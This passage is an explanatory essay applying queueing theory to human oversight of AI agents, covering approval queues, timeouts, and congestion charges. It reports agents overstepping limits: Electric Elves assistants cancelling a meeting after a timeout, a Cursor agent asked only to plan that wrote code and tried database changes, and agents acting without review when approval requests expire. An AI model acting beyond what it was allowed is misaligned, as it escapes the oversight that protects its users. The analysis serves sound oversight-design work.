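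Cummings and Mitchell gave the participants four levels of help, with three people at each. One group worked from a table of times and another from a coloured timeline. A third had a timeline that also highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested ways to relieve them, such as postponing a target. For the last group, software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds, an arrangement engineers call management by exception.

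Software measured the waits by logging each participant's mouse clicks. The mean wait was 81.5 seconds for the interaction, 35.0 seconds in the queue and 263.7 seconds for problems that nobody had noticed. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including the waits from the harder session in the formula reduced predicted capacity by 36% under management by exception and by up to 67% with other kinds of help.

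### Why unnoticed problems cost more than the queue

Four drones that mostly fly themselves seldom need a person at the same moment, so queues are rare and short. A drone in the queue waits only until the operator finishes with the ones ahead of it, but an unnoticed problem lasts until something draws the operator's attention, which Cummings and Mitchell say can take seconds to minutes. These problems typically arose when a participant forgot to arm and fire, which left a drone circling over its target, or failed to see that a drone was flying into a danger zone.

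More help with planning did not necessarily make people more alert. The group with highlighted busy periods tried so hard to smooth the future schedule that they neglected what was happening now. In the harder session, they had significantly more unnoticed waiting than the management-by-exception group, and several long queues built up late in the session, when multiple difficult plan changes were due. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that these participants were not effectively controlling even their four drones.

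Management by exception reduced the operator's work because the software could fire at the planned target, but the operator still had to notice when the plan needed to change. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), a fuller account of the experiment, reports that the management-by-exception group performed best on several measures but destroyed friendly targets more often than the other groups. The 30-second veto worked like a timeout after which the drone acted without approval, so an operator who overlooked a mistaken attack in effect allowed it.

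The experiment had only three people in each group, too few to establish how much each kind of help changes capacity. Unnoticed waiting had a standard deviation of almost four minutes, and the overall difference across the four kinds of help was not statistically significant. There is better evidence that unnoticed waiting took up more time than the queue, because it did so in both sessions and its share did not differ significantly between the groups. But this may not hold for teams larger than four drones. In the finite-source model, time in line grows from about 0.7 minutes with four agents to 20 minutes with twenty, so the queue could account for most of the waiting in a larger team.

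The amended formula is also hard to use for prediction, because the waits it takes as input depend on the number of vehicles. In the running example, with no unnoticed problems, the waits measured in a team of four would give a fan-out of 7.6. The waits measured in a team of ten would give 4, although 7.5 agents are at work in that team on average. The prediction would be close to the actual team size only for a team of about six.

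The formula also counts queueing as if it took up the overseer's time. While an agent waits 4 minutes in line, the overseer is reviewing other agents, and the equation already includes those reviews. Unnoticed waiting is different, because Cummings and Mitchell recorded it only when the operator was doing nothing else. That time was lost to the whole team, so it makes sense to treat it as extra interaction time. The fall in capacity is therefore more plausible as a measure of lost attention than of queueing. Cummings and Mitchell present the formula as an upper limit, not an exact forecast.

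An approval request makes some of this waiting avoidable because the agent signals that it needs help. This works only if the supervisor sees the request, and an agent may sit idle for an hour because its request is in a window the supervisor hasn't opened. An agent that has gone wrong without detecting it sends no request, so the supervisor still has to notice the problem.

### Radio calls for twelve air taxis

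Aviation researchers now use queueing theory to decide how many aircraft a remote pilot can supervise. In a 2025 NASA study, *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, Saephan and Sadler estimated the delays for one pilot with 4 to 12 automated air taxis flying between San Jose and San Francisco. The aircraft fly themselves, but the pilot must call air traffic control for permission to depart, cross controlled airspace and land, and must report when an aircraft leaves a controlled zone. A northbound flight requires seven such calls.

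Saephan and Sadler took the call lengths from an earlier experiment in which 12 licensed pilots managed either 4 or 12 simulated aircraft. They timed 1,075 exchanges, each from the moment the pilot pressed the radio button to the end of the conversation. The average was 14.6 seconds with 4 aircraft and 13.6 with 12, and they estimated the averages for the numbers in between. They then simulated 1,000 half-hour periods for each number of aircraft to find how often calls would be due, and put those rates into the simple queue formula.

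| Aircraft | Utilization | Mean time in line |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 6 seconds |
| 6 | 42% | 10 seconds |
| 8 | 55% | 17 seconds |
| 10 | 68% | 30 seconds |
| 12 | 80% | 56 seconds |

With 8 or more aircraft, a new call is more likely than not to wait. Tripling the fleet from 4 to 12 makes the average time in line almost ten times as long. The pilot also gets fewer breaks. The longest stretch of continuous calls was 59 seconds in one simulated run with 4 aircraft and 11.5 minutes in one with 12. Saephan and Sadler favour 6 to 10 aircraft, which keep the pilot busy 40% to 70% of the time. Earlier studies found that people perform well in that range.

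The simple formula suits this case better than the finite-source queue, because an aircraft keeps flying towards its next checkpoint even when an earlier call is still waiting. But the formula treats the standard deviation of call lengths as equal to their mean, as in an exponential distribution. The measured calls varied far less, with a standard deviation of about 5 seconds and a mean of 14. The standard correction for this would cut the 56 seconds in line to a little over 30.

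Another simplification makes the delays look too short. The simulated pilot moves from one call to the next without a pause, which Saephan and Sadler acknowledge is unrealistic. With 12 aircraft, a call falls due about every 17 seconds and takes almost 14. If the pilot needed three and a half seconds to find the next aircraft and recall where it was going, utilization would reach 100% and the queue would grow without limit. The pilots in the original experiment rated their workload with 12 aircraft close to the top of the scale, which suggests that they had other work besides the calls.

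The radio measure starts only after the pilot has chosen an aircraft and worked out its situation. Leaving out that time may also explain why calls became slightly shorter with more aircraft, whereas Olsen and Wood's players spent more effort on each robot in larger teams.

### Several overseers and a deadline

Designs for overseeing AI agents have begun to include the reply time. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes a way to turn legal and company rules into checks that run while an agent works. Some checks block an action, and others suspend it and send it to a person. The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, and Besanson argues that you can tell whether a person is really "in the loop" by measuring the queue.

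The framework allows for several overseers who share one line. If requests arrive independently and review times are exponential, the formula is

mean time in line = P(wait) / (c × review rate − arrival rate),

where c is the number of overseers and P(wait) is the chance that all of them are busy when a request arrives. The review rate is for one overseer, and the arrival rate is the total from all agents. With one overseer, P(wait) is the utilization, and adding the review itself gives the simple formula for reply time.

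In the running example, requests from eight agents that keep working while they wait would each spend 16 minutes in line for one engineer, but only about 30 seconds if there were two. If the second engineer brings another eight agents and the two engineers share a line, each request spends about 7.5 minutes in it, less than half as long as if they worked separately. The mean reply time falls from 18 minutes to 9.5, so the agent with the database table should ask. The saving depends on either engineer being able to review any of the sixteen agents in 2 minutes, which is doubtful if each knows only half the projects.

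Besanson also suggests telling agents the rules in advance so they propose fewer actions that need a person's approval, and argues that halving the requests can help an overloaded queue more than adding staff. Whether it does depends on how many overseers there already are. If the eight agents with one engineer sent half as many requests, the mean reply time would fall from 18 minutes to 3.6, but adding a second engineer instead would cut it to 2.5. An extra person makes much less difference to a staff of ten. Informing the agents may still be cheaper, since it doesn't add a salary.

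A wait is acceptable if it fits within the "reversibility window", the time within which an action can be undone without compounding cost. Besanson calls an escalation structurally too slow if the expected wait is longer than this window. The organisation can then add overseers, block such actions or treat unanswered requests as denied. Besanson also lists escalating earlier as a remedy, but stricter escalation rules send more requests to the same people, which lengthens the wait by the framework's own formula.

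When an agent has already acted, the natural deadline for review is the point at which the action can no longer be reversed, such as when a bank can no longer recall a payment. If the agent is holding the action back, the deadline depends on how much harm the delay would do. In Besanson's example of this second case, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to 600 seconds for a manager, and the software denies it if no answer comes. The company chooses the 600-second limit.

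Comparing the window with the average wait is also too lenient, because many requests take longer than average. In the simple queue, reply times follow an exponential distribution if the overseer takes requests in order. With seven agents that keep working while they wait, the mean reply time is 9 minutes, which is inside a 10-minute window. But if every request stayed in line until the overseer answered it, a third of the answers would come too late. To cut that share to 5%, the mean would have to be about 3.3 minutes, and one overseer could supervise only three such agents.

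## The third view: timeouts keep the queue in check

On the third view, timeouts protect both the agent and the overseer. An agent that takes its fallback action after a set time loses only a limited number of minutes. The overseer's queue gets shorter each time an agent times out, which happens most often when the queue is long.

### Assistants that took decisions back

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes an early office trial of the idea. The system, Electric Elves, gave each member of a research group at the University of Southern California a software assistant called Friday. Friday's jobs included telling colleagues whether its user would get to a meeting on time. The user generally knew best, but might be away from the desk and not answer while everyone else waited in the meeting room.

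The first version learned from users' past choices when to ask and when to decide alone. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely, so colleagues wasted time when the user didn't answer. The developers then added a five-minute timeout, after which Friday decided for itself. This helped, but the system still made mistakes when it ran around the clock. One Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the timeout forced it to choose. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give. A third postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

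Some of these mistakes came from poor learning, but the fixed timeout made things worse by returning risky decisions to an assistant that was bad at making them. Scerri and colleagues replaced it with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps that either hand the decision to someone or allow more time for it. In their notation, H(5)A means "ask the human, wait five minutes, then let the agent decide." D is a step that allows more time, so HDA means that Friday asks, postpones the meeting if no answer comes, and decides alone if there is still no answer later.

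### Computing the best waiting time

To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues calculate what each is worth on average. They need to know how good the human's and the agent's decisions are, how soon the human is likely to reply, how fast the cost of delay mounts, and what it costs to buy time. If the quality of both decisions stays constant, asking and then taking the decision back at time T is worth

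∫₀ᵀ p(t) × [Q_H − W(t)] dt + S(T) × [Q_A − W(T)].

Here Q_H and Q_A are the values of the human's and the agent's decisions, and W(t) is the total loss from delay up to time t. p(t) is the likelihood of a reply at time t, and S(T) is the chance that none has come by time T. The first term covers replies that arrive in time, and the second covers cases where the agent has to decide.

The best T is where waiting slightly longer neither helps nor hurts. Setting the derivative to zero gives

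p(T) × (Q_H − Q_A) = S(T) × W′(T),

where W′(T) is the cost of delay per minute at that point. Dividing both sides by S(T) turns p(T) into the chance of a reply in the next moment, given that none has come so far. The agent should therefore keep waiting while

chance of a reply in the next moment × value of the reply over the fallback action > cost of that moment's delay.

Suppose a user's answer is worth 5 units more than Friday's guess. Users at their workstations took five minutes to respond on average, so a reply had roughly a 20% chance of arriving each minute, and another minute of waiting is worth about 1 unit. If delay loses 0.1 units a minute at first, and this doubles every five minutes as people gather in the meeting room, Friday should wait about 17 minutes. When Friday reached users on a handheld device, the average response took an hour. Another minute is worth only about 0.08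 units in that case, so Friday should not wait.

Buying time is most useful when the chance of a reply is moderate. A user who is very unlikely to answer will probably not do so even with extra time, and one who answers quickly doesn't need it. Scerri and colleagues also generated random teams of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, with the harm from delay growing at an accelerating rate. In 70% of cases, the best strategy was to hand over control more than once. When the harm grew fast, it was usually best to give the best decision-maker a brief chance and then take the decision back.

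### What the office trial showed

Ten people used the improved assistants heavily between June and December 2000. The assistants monitored nearly 700 meetings, and for most users about half were delayed or cancelled. The assistants usually made at least half of the delays on their own. Each one planned ahead for the possible replies and the user's movements, and could postpone the same meeting at most three times. According to Scerri and colleagues, none of the earlier catastrophes recurred, and in most of the remaining errors the assistant asked the user a few minutes too soon.

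Their calculations suggest why a timeout mattered. For a small meeting with the user in the office, deciding alone was worth 14.8 units, asking first and then deciding was worth 41.9, and asking and waiting forever was worth −277. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first was worth no more than deciding alone. The −277 figure depends heavily on the assumption that the harm from delay grows exponentially. That assumption matters less when choosing between the other two strategies, because neither allows a long delay.

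The assistants also collected bids to choose the presenter for research meetings. Conditions varied so little between meetings that the developers could replace the planning software for this decision with three lines of code that asked the team leader, waited and then decided. In a rerun of three past auctions, the two versions closed the bidding within a few hours of each other. A simple timeout can evidently work well if replies and the harm from delay are predictable.

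The trial has limits as evidence for timeouts in general. The users belonged to the research group that built the system, and the improved version differed from the old one in more than its timeouts. People also adjusted to the software. Some arrived at meetings a minute or two early so that their assistant would not treat them as late and postpone the meeting.

When Scerri and colleagues raised the expected response time in their model, Friday asked its user in fewer situations, and if the expected time was long enough, it didn't ask at all. A slow overseer of many agents would therefore receive fewer requests, which would limit the queue somewhat even before any request expires. But each Friday had its own user and treated each decision in isolation. Scerri and colleagues left the interaction between decisions to future work, noting that giving one person many decisions makes a prompt answer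 to any of them less likely.

### When one agent should give up

The waiting rule won't necessarily lead agents to choose short timeouts. If the chance of a reply stays constant from minute to minute and each minute's delay does no more harm than the last, the case for waiting never weakens. An agent that was right to start waiting should therefore never stop.

Mandelbaum and Shimkin (2000), in *A model for rational abandonments from invisible queues*, study this problem for telephone callers who can't see the line but know from experience how long waits tend to be. A caller keeps waiting while the chance of an answer in the next minute is greater than the loss from waiting that minute divided by the value of being served. For the agent with the database table, a reply is worth 5 units more than deleting without approval, and each minute of delay loses half a unit, so it should wait while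 the chance of a reply is above 10% a minute.

When agents keep working while they wait, an agent's chance of a reply in the next minute is the same however long it has already waited, so asking and then timing out is never the best choice. With seven agents, the mean reply time is 9 minutes and the chance is about 11% a minute, so an agent should ask and wait for the reply. With eight, the mean is 18 minutes and the chance is under 6%, so it should not ask.

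The result holds even if other agents give up. Their leaving makes very long lines rare, so a request that has waited a long time is probably near the front, and its chance of a reply rises as it waits. Mandelbaum and Shimkin prove that in the simplest kind of queue, with any number of servers, each caller should either stay until served or hang up as soon as they hear there is a wait.

Real callers hang up after waiting a while, so Mandelbaum and Shimkin add to their model a small chance that the system has lost the call. This becomes more likely the longer the caller waits, and eventually the chance of an answer starts to fall. Suppose five agents share the engineer, the mean reply time is 4.5 minutes, and 5% of requests get lost. The agent with the database table should then wait about 14 minutes, because by then its request is more likely lost than still in line.

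Requests can be lost in practice. In Stockholm, Conny Palm collected data on telephone users who sometimes misdialled, heard no ringing tone and waited for a connection that would never come. An agent can be left waiting in the same way if the engineer has gone home or closed the window with the request in it. Mandelbaum and Shimkin suggest that lost requests can also represent other irregularities, such as changes in the number of servers.

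Timeouts also make sense when each further minute of delay does more harm than the one before, as it did for Friday's meetings. *Rational Abandonment from Tele-Queues* shows that this is enough to make callers leave partway through their wait, even when no requests are lost. Haviv and Ritov find in *Homogeneous customers renege from invisible queues at random times* that even identical customers may then give up at different times, as each tries to outwait the others. Hassin and Haviv show in *Equilibrium strategies for queues with impatient customers* that if an answer loses all its value at a known time, those who join the line should wait until exactly then.

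Given these results, a timeout is mainly a safeguard for when the overseer is absent or a decision is becoming urgent. If the overseer is only busy, an agent that follows its own interest may have no reason to set one, even though giving up would help the other agents.

### How giving up shortens the line

The benefit to the others is well understood from call centres. Palm also modelled callers who run out of patience. If each caller in line is equally likely to hang up in any minute, a line that is twice as long loses callers twice as fast. At some length, callers leave faster than new ones arrive, and the line stops growing. Zeltyn's *Abandonment and Customers’ Patience in Tele-Queues* (2005) gives a short proof that such a queue is stable at any arrival rate, even one above capacity.

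*Designing a Call Center with Impatient Customers* (Garnett, Mandelbaum and Reiman, 2002) shows that in a large, overloaded call centre, the share of callers who hang up equals the shortfall in capacity. Suppose twelve agents that keep working while they wait send 40 requests an hour to an engineer who can review 30. Without timeouts, the queue would grow by about 10 requests an hour, reaching 80 after an eight-hour day. With timeouts, about 10 requests an hour expire. The length of the timeout makes little difference to that number, because the engineer still can't review more than 30 requests an hour.

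Slightly more requests expire with a single overseer and short timeouts. These figures come from the standard formula for a queue with a fixed timeout, and the time in line includes requests that expire.

| Timeout | Expired requests per hour | Mean time in line |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 13 | 3 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 11 | 7 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 10 | 16 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 10 | 55 minutes |

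With a five-minute timeout, the queue sometimes empties, leaving the engineer idle about a tenth of the time. Raising the timeout from ten minutes to an hour keeps only about one more request an hour from expiring, and it makes the average wait nearly eight times as long. This is a strong argument for timeouts when an overseer has more requests than they can review.

All of this assumes that an expired request leaves the queue. A stale request, which stays in line after its agent has stopped waiting, still takes up the overseer's time, so its expiry doesn't relieve the queue. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to designing the software that runs agents, has a rule that stopping an agent withdraws all its open requests.

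Timeouts can also help an overseer who isn't overloaded. Garnett and colleagues consider 50 telephone operators who receive 48 one-minute calls a minute. If no caller ever hangs up, the average wait is about 21 seconds. If callers will wait two minutes on average, only 3.1% hang up, but the rest wait less than 4 seconds. Turning away 3.1% of calls at random would cut the average wait to about 9 seconds. Hanging up works better because callers do it at the busiest moments, when each departure shortens the wait for many people behind.

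Software agents have an advantage over callers because a programmer can give them all the same timeout, while human patience varies. Zeltyn reports that, for a given average patience, the fewest callers give up when all are willing to wait exactly the same time. In the example with 40 requests an hour, 13 requests expire each hour with a fixed 5-minute timeout. About 15 would expire if the timeouts varied randomly around the same average.

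Service can be poor even when a queue is stable. Zeltyn gives figures for a telephone company's call centre on three days in November 1999. On the best day, the average wait was 72 seconds and staff answered 81% of calls. On the worst day, the queue was still bounded, but the average wait was 376 seconds and staff answered only 24% of calls.

### Twenty agents with five-minute timeouts

Garnett and colleagues assume that callers who hang up do not call back. But an agent whose request expires usually carries on with its task and soon reaches another step that needs approval. Timeouts therefore increase the number of requests from agents that stop work while they wait.

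In the running example, with 20 such agents and no timeouts, the overseer reviews all 30 requests they send each hour, and the mean reply time is about 22 minutes. Now suppose each agent gives up after 5 minutes in line, takes its fallback action and works for another 18 minutes. The following rough estimate is based on the running example, not on a published experiment.

The overseer can't keep up with 20 agents, so the line stays long enough that almost every request spends close to 5 minutes in it, whether or not it gets a review. At any moment, one agent is under review and the other 19 are either working or in line. Each of them spends 18 minutes working and about 5 in line, so together they send about 19 requests every 23 minutes, or 50 an hour.

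| | No timeout | 5-minute timeout |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per hour | 30 | about 50 |
| Reviewed per hour | 30 | 30 |
| Expired per hour | 0 | about 20 |
| Mean reply time, if reviewed | 22 minutes | up to 7 minutes |
| Agents at work, on average | 9 | about 15 |

Random variation slightly increases the number of requests that expire, because the overseer occasionally runs out of requests to review. With this variation included, there are about 52 requests an hour, of which about 23 expire. With 10-minute timeouts, between 11 and 14 an hour would expire.

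In this example, timeouts help the agents a great deal. Six more of them are working at any moment, and those that get an answer get it much sooner. The overseer gains less. The line is shorter, but the overseer still answers about 30 requests an hour and has hardly a free minute.

With timeouts, the overseer also sees a smaller share of what the agents do. Without them, each agent reaches 1.5 steps an hour that need approval, and the overseer checks all of them. With timeouts, each agent reaches 2.5 such steps an hour but the overseer still checks only 1.5, so about one step an hour per agent goes ahead, or doesn't, without anyone looking at it.

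### What happens when nobody answers

The harm from expired requests depends on the fallback action. Suppose every request were like the one about the database table, where one deletion in ten would destroy something valuable. If agents act when their requests expire, about 18 of the 20 unreviewed deletions each hour are useful and 2 destroy something that a careful overseer would have saved. If agents drop the step, they avoid those 2 losses but miss out on the 18 useful deletions. An agent that drops a step may also be unable to continue, and then it would not return to 18 minutes of useful work as the estimate assumes.

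Many designs treat silence as refusal. El Bruno's *What Happens When Nobody Approves the Agent?* (2026) describes a sample program for Microsoft's Agent Framework that gives the user five seconds to answer, repeats the request up to five times, and then denies the action, on the principle that "Silence is not consent." That suits someone sitting at the screen, but an overseer who spends two minutes on each review and has other requests waiting would seldom answer within 25 seconds, so the agent would almost never get to act. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code denies actions that need approval in unattended runs that start in its default manual mode, unless the user has set up a rule or a program to approve them.

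The right default can also depend on the action. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes an architecture for multi-agent systems in which each approval request has a deadline and policy defines what is safe to do when the deadline passes. This addresses the main fault of the early version of Friday, which used the same five-minute timeout and the same fallback for every decision.

Other tools carry on after a timeout, at least when the agent has asked a question rather than requested permission. *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* (Mercer, 2026) describes an optional Codex setting that can let a question resolve itself after 60 seconds. In July 2026, Claude Code users discovered a similar timer that was not in the release notes. nocode.tech reports that the timer did not apply to permission prompts. But many teams had switched those prompts off or approved deployment commands in advance,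 so a question was their last chance to step in.

The difference between a question and a permission request can disappear in practice. A user of Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, describes an example in a forum bug report titled *While planning, agent questions timing out resulted in agent writing code*. The user had asked the agent only to draw up a plan. When the agent's questions timed out, it built what it had planned and tried to apply changes to a database.

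An agent may have a better option than acting or dropping the step. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models agents that continue with other parts of the task while a question is open and can also search existing records for the answer. If an agent finds the answer before the overseer replies, it withdraws the question, leaving the overseer with one fewer request. This works for missing facts, such as a supplier's price, but an agent can't find permission to delete a table by searching unless someone has already written the permission down.

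## The fourth view: agents deciding alone crowd the overseer

An agent deciding when to ask and how long to wait treats the overseer's reply time as fixed, although that time depends on what all the agents do. On the fourth view, this makes the queue too long, and agents that each do what is best for themselves all end up worse off.

### Two robots and one manager

Goodrich, Crandall and Stimpson (2003), in *Neglect Tolerant Teaming*, illustrate the problem with an example in which two robots must cross a room as fast as possible. The southern corridor is the quickest route, but it is so narrow that a human manager must steer the robot with a joystick. The middle corridor is wider, and a robot can get through with occasional directions from the manager. The northern corridor is wide enough for a robot to drive alone, but it takes the longest.

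Steering takes all the manager's attention. When Goodrich and colleagues had 32 students drive simulated robots, a robot under joystick control stopped about half a second after the student turned to something else. So if only one robot asks for steering, the other gets no help and has to go north. If both ask for steering, the manager gets confused, and both robots lose time before going through the middle. If both ask only for directions, the manager can help both.

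Goodrich and colleagues simplified this into a grid world to test learning algorithms, with gates that close to represent the manager's limited attention. Heading for the shortest passage is equivalent to asking for steering, and avoiding it is equivalent to asking for directions. The table shows the number of steps a robot needs to reach its goal.

| This robot's choice | Other robot asks for steering | Other robot asks for directions |
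|---|---|---|
| Ask for steering | 16 | 7 |
| Ask for directions | 19 | 11 |

Two robots that can ask for steering face a prisoner's dilemma. Each robot crosses sooner if it asks, whatever the other does. But when both ask, each takes 16 steps instead of the 11 it would take if neither asked.

Assigning the corridors would give the manager one more task and leave the robots unattended for longer. Goodrich and colleagues reject having a central program decide for both robots because they want a team that keeps working when one part fails. They also reject learning methods that aim for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no robot gains by changing its choice alone. The only such equilibrium here has both robots taking 16 steps.

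Goodrich and colleagues propose two other methods. In Relaxed Negotiation, each robot has a target for how well it should do. It repeats its last choice if the result met the target and otherwise chooses at random. The target starts high and moves slowly towards the results the robot gets. At first nothing satisfies both robots, so they keep trying different choices. As the targets fall, the first outcome good enough for both is usually the one in which each takes 11 steps, and then neither has a reason to change. They consider the method too slow for practical use, because the robots would have to learn again for each new environment and workload.

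The other method, BEANS, gives each robot several "experts" with different aims, such as a quick trip now or a short path for both robots. The experts put beans into bins that stand for policies, and the robot follows the policy with the most beans. The robot gives more weight to experts whose advice has worked. Robots using BEANS usually learned to cooperate. When a person directed the other robot, the BEANS robot cooperated if the person did and otherwise adapted. But a designer has to list the useful policies in advance, which may be impossible for a larger team.

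This demonstrates the dilemma more than it measures it. The grid world has gates but no manager, and Goodrich and colleagues say their brief account is not enough to validate either method. Cooperation is also easier to learn when the same two robots meet repeatedly than when agents come and go. Unlike steering, an approval request seldom takes all of an overseer's attention. It takes a few minutes and harms other agents by making them wait longer.

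### Customers who count only their own wait

Economists have a model for that kind of harm. Naor (1969), in *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls*, considers customers who arrive at random, see how many others are in the queue, and either join or leave. Each customer gets a reward R for being served and loses C for each hour spent waiting or in service. If the server can handle μ customers an hour, a customer who finds i others there expects to stay (i + 1)/μ hours, and gains by joining as long as

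R ≥ (i + 1) × C/μ.

In the running example, the overseer can review 30 requests an hour. If a unit of value is $2, a reply is worth $10 to the agent with the database table, and waiting costs $60 an hour. Each request ahead adds $2 to the cost of asking, so an agent that sees the queue joins if there are at most four requests ahead of its own. With exactly four ahead, it expects to wait ten minutes and breaks even.

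Self-interested agents therefore let the queue grow to five, however often new requests come up. Naor points out that this alone makes it doubtful that five is the best limit for the group. A request delays every agent that arrives while it is still in the queue, so it delays more agents when requests are frequent. If 30 requests come up an hour, a limit of five produces 25 reviews an hour and a combined gain of $100. With a limit of two, the overseer reviews only 20 requests an hour, but the combined gain rises to $140 because the waits are much shorter.

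Naor proves that the group's best limit is never above the one customers choose for themselves, and is often below it. A manager can enforce the lower limit with a rule or with a toll, which in this example must be more than $4 and no more than $6. Naor notes that the rule would need careful explanation, since it turns away customers who would have gained by joining. The conflict between individual and group interests remains if service times follow a different distribution, and *On Optimal Balking Rules and Toll Charges in the GI/M/1 Queuing Process* finds it with other arrival patterns too.

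### When agents cannot see the queue

When an agent sends a request, it often doesn't know how many others are open. In *Congestion Tolls for Poisson Queuing Processes*, Hilderbrand and Edelson (1975) study tolls for customers who can decide not to join a queue. Hassin and Haviv use this work in *To Queue or Not to Queue*, a survey of research on self-interested customers, to derive what happens when those customers cannot see the queue.

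If agents together send λ requests an hour, the mean reply time is 1/(μ − λ), and each request gains R − C/(μ − λ) on average. While that gain is positive, it pays another agent to ask. The number of requests therefore rises until the gain is zero, which happens at

λ = μ − C/R.

In the example this is 30 − 6 = 24 requests an hour. The mean reply time is then ten minutes, so an agent loses $10 by waiting for an answer worth $10.

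The combined gain of all the agents is λ × [R − C/(μ − λ)]. It is greatest where one more request adds as much value as it costs:

R = C/(μ − λ) + λC/(μ − λ)².

The first term on the right is the cost of the agent's own wait. The other is the congestion cost, which agents that decide alone leave out. Solving the equation gives

λ = μ − √(Cμ/R),

or about 16.6 requests an hour. The mean reply time is then 4.5 minutes, and the agents gain about $92 an hour between them.

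| Requests per hour | Mean reply time | Delay one more request causes others | Combined gain per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 minutes | 1.5 minutes | $70 |
| 16.6 | 4.5 minutes | 5.5 minutes | $92 |
| 20 | 6 minutes | 12 minutes | $80 |
| 22 | 7.5 minutes | 21 minutes | $55 |
| 24 | 10 minutes | 40 minutes | $0 |

These models describe customers, so applying them to AI agents is an inference. It holds only to the extent that agents consider their own waiting time when deciding whether to ask for approval. A coding agent that asks because a permission setting requires it doesn't make that choice, though its developer or user may have made a similar one when choosing the setting.

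With that assumption, agents in the example that keep working while they wait send 3.3 requests an hour each, and up to about five of them can ask every time without conflict. Seven asking every time gain only $23 an hour between them, a quarter of what five gain. With eight or more, the wait would be too long to be worthwhile if every agent asked every time, so some requests go unsent. But if none asked, there would be no queue and each would want to ask, so they settle at 24 requests an hour in total and gain nothing. Agents that stop work when they ask would crowd the overseer less.

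A faster overseer does not solve the problem if there are enough unsent requests. Suppose a better interface halves the review time, so the engineer can handle 60 requests an hour. Agents deciding alone would then send 54 an hour. Each request would still wait ten minutes, and the agents would still gain nothing, whereas coordinated agents could gain about $280 an hour.

### A charge for each request

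A charge of about $5.50 per request would bring agents to the joint optimum. It leaves $4.50 of the reply's value to cover the wait, so agents stop sending more requests when the mean reply time reaches 4.5 minutes. The charge equals the cost of the 5.5 minutes of delay that one more request then causes for others. Hassin and Haviv show that the same rule gives the best charge when customers value the service differently.

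Agents that pay this charge still break even, and the whole $92 an hour goes to whoever collects it. If one company owns the agents and employs the overseer, no money needs to change hands, and software can subtract the charge before an agent decides whether to ask. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* recommends charging agents for the attention each question uses, alongside central coordination.

An agent could also estimate the delay it causes from two times it can observe. In the simple queue,

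delay to others = (mean reply time)² / mean review time − mean reply time.

With ten-minute replies and two-minute reviews, this delay is 100/2 − 10 = 40 minutes. An agent that counted it as well as its own delay would stop asking when the mean reply time passed 4.5 minutes, rather than 10 minutes.

Priority rules can sometimes replace a charge. Hassin and Haviv consider a customer who is served only when nobody else is there and who gives way to anyone who arrives. This customer delays no one, so what is best for the customer is also best for the group. At the joint optimum, such a request would take ten minutes on average, which is exactly when asking stops being worthwhile. They also show that if customers know how long their service will take, and the shortest jobs always come first, self-interested customers join exactly when they should. Haviv and Oz (2015), in *Regulating an observable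 M/M/1 queue*, propose other methods that need no payments.

Both priority rules described by Hassin and Haviv let a new arrival interrupt a job in progress. A computer loses little time switching jobs, but an engineer who interrupts a review has to remember later what it was about. The lost time would cancel some of the benefit.

### Minor questions that push out important ones

So far every request has had the same value. When values differ, agents deciding alone may also fill the queue with low-value requests. Suppose some agents have minor questions, for which a reply is worth $2 and a minute of delay costs 10 cents. These agents are willing to wait 20 minutes, twice as long as the agent with the database table.

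If 10 minor questions an hour come up, all of them enter the queue. The total still settles at 24 requests an hour, so the agents with $10 requests send only 14 instead of 24. If the supply of minor questions is unlimited, they fill the queue until the mean reply time is 20 minutes, and the agents with important requests stop asking. The engineer is then busy 90% of the time with $2 questions, while agents delete database tables without approval.

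Hassin and Haviv attribute this result to Balachandran and Schaefer. A queue of self-interested customers favours those with the highest reward relative to their cost of waiting, but those customers may not gain the most from the service. Here, a well-run queue of important requests would gain $92 an hour, compared with $28 for an equally well-run queue of minor ones. The argument is strongest when minor questions are plentiful and can wait with little loss, as with agents that can switch to other work.

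### The race to outwait other agents

Timeouts give agents another way to compete. The twelve agents from the third view send 40 requests an hour to an engineer who can review 30. If they all use the same timeout, and waiting and review time each cost $1 a minute, the standard queue formula gives the following results.

| Timeout | Reviewed per hour | Mean time in line | Combined gain per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
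| 1 minute | 21 | 0.6 minutes | $144 |
| 2 minutes | 23 | 1.2 minutes | $137 |
| 5 minutes | 27 | 3.3 minutes | $84 |
| 8 minutes | 28 | 5.5 minutes | $6 |
| 10 minutes | 29 | 7.1 minutes | −$54 |

The agents as a group do best with a timeout of about one minute. They gain more than the $92 possible without timeouts, because requests expire mostly when the queue is long.

But no agent would want to keep that timeout. Suppose all of them give up after five minutes. An agent that has waited that long is next in line, because every agent ahead of it has either reached the overseer or given up. The current review will take another two minutes on average, and the agent's own review two more. Staying therefore costs about $4 and brings a reply worth $10. The same reasoning applies if everyone gives up after one minute, or after eight.

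Each agent thus gains by waiting slightly longer than the rest, but if they all do so, none gets ahead. When everyone's timeout rises from five minutes to eight, the overseer reviews only about one more request an hour, and the longer waits use up nearly all of the gain from asking. If timeouts rise further, asking loses money on average, and some agents would do better not to ask.

This logic underlies Mandelbaum and Shimkin's finding that callers in the simplest queues should hang up at once or not at all. In the version of the model where customers can't tell when their service begins, Hassin and Haviv show that nobody who joins gives up. The race therefore ends at the outcome derived above, where the agents send 24 of their 40 possible requests, wait ten minutes for each reply and gain nothing. The overseer reviews three fewer requests an hour than with five-minute timeouts.

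The loss is smaller if an agent can tell immediately whether the overseer is free, as Mandelbaum and Shimkin assume. Agents that find the overseer free get quick answers, worth about $50 an hour in total in this example. For agents that have to wait, the delay still cancels out the reply's whole value.

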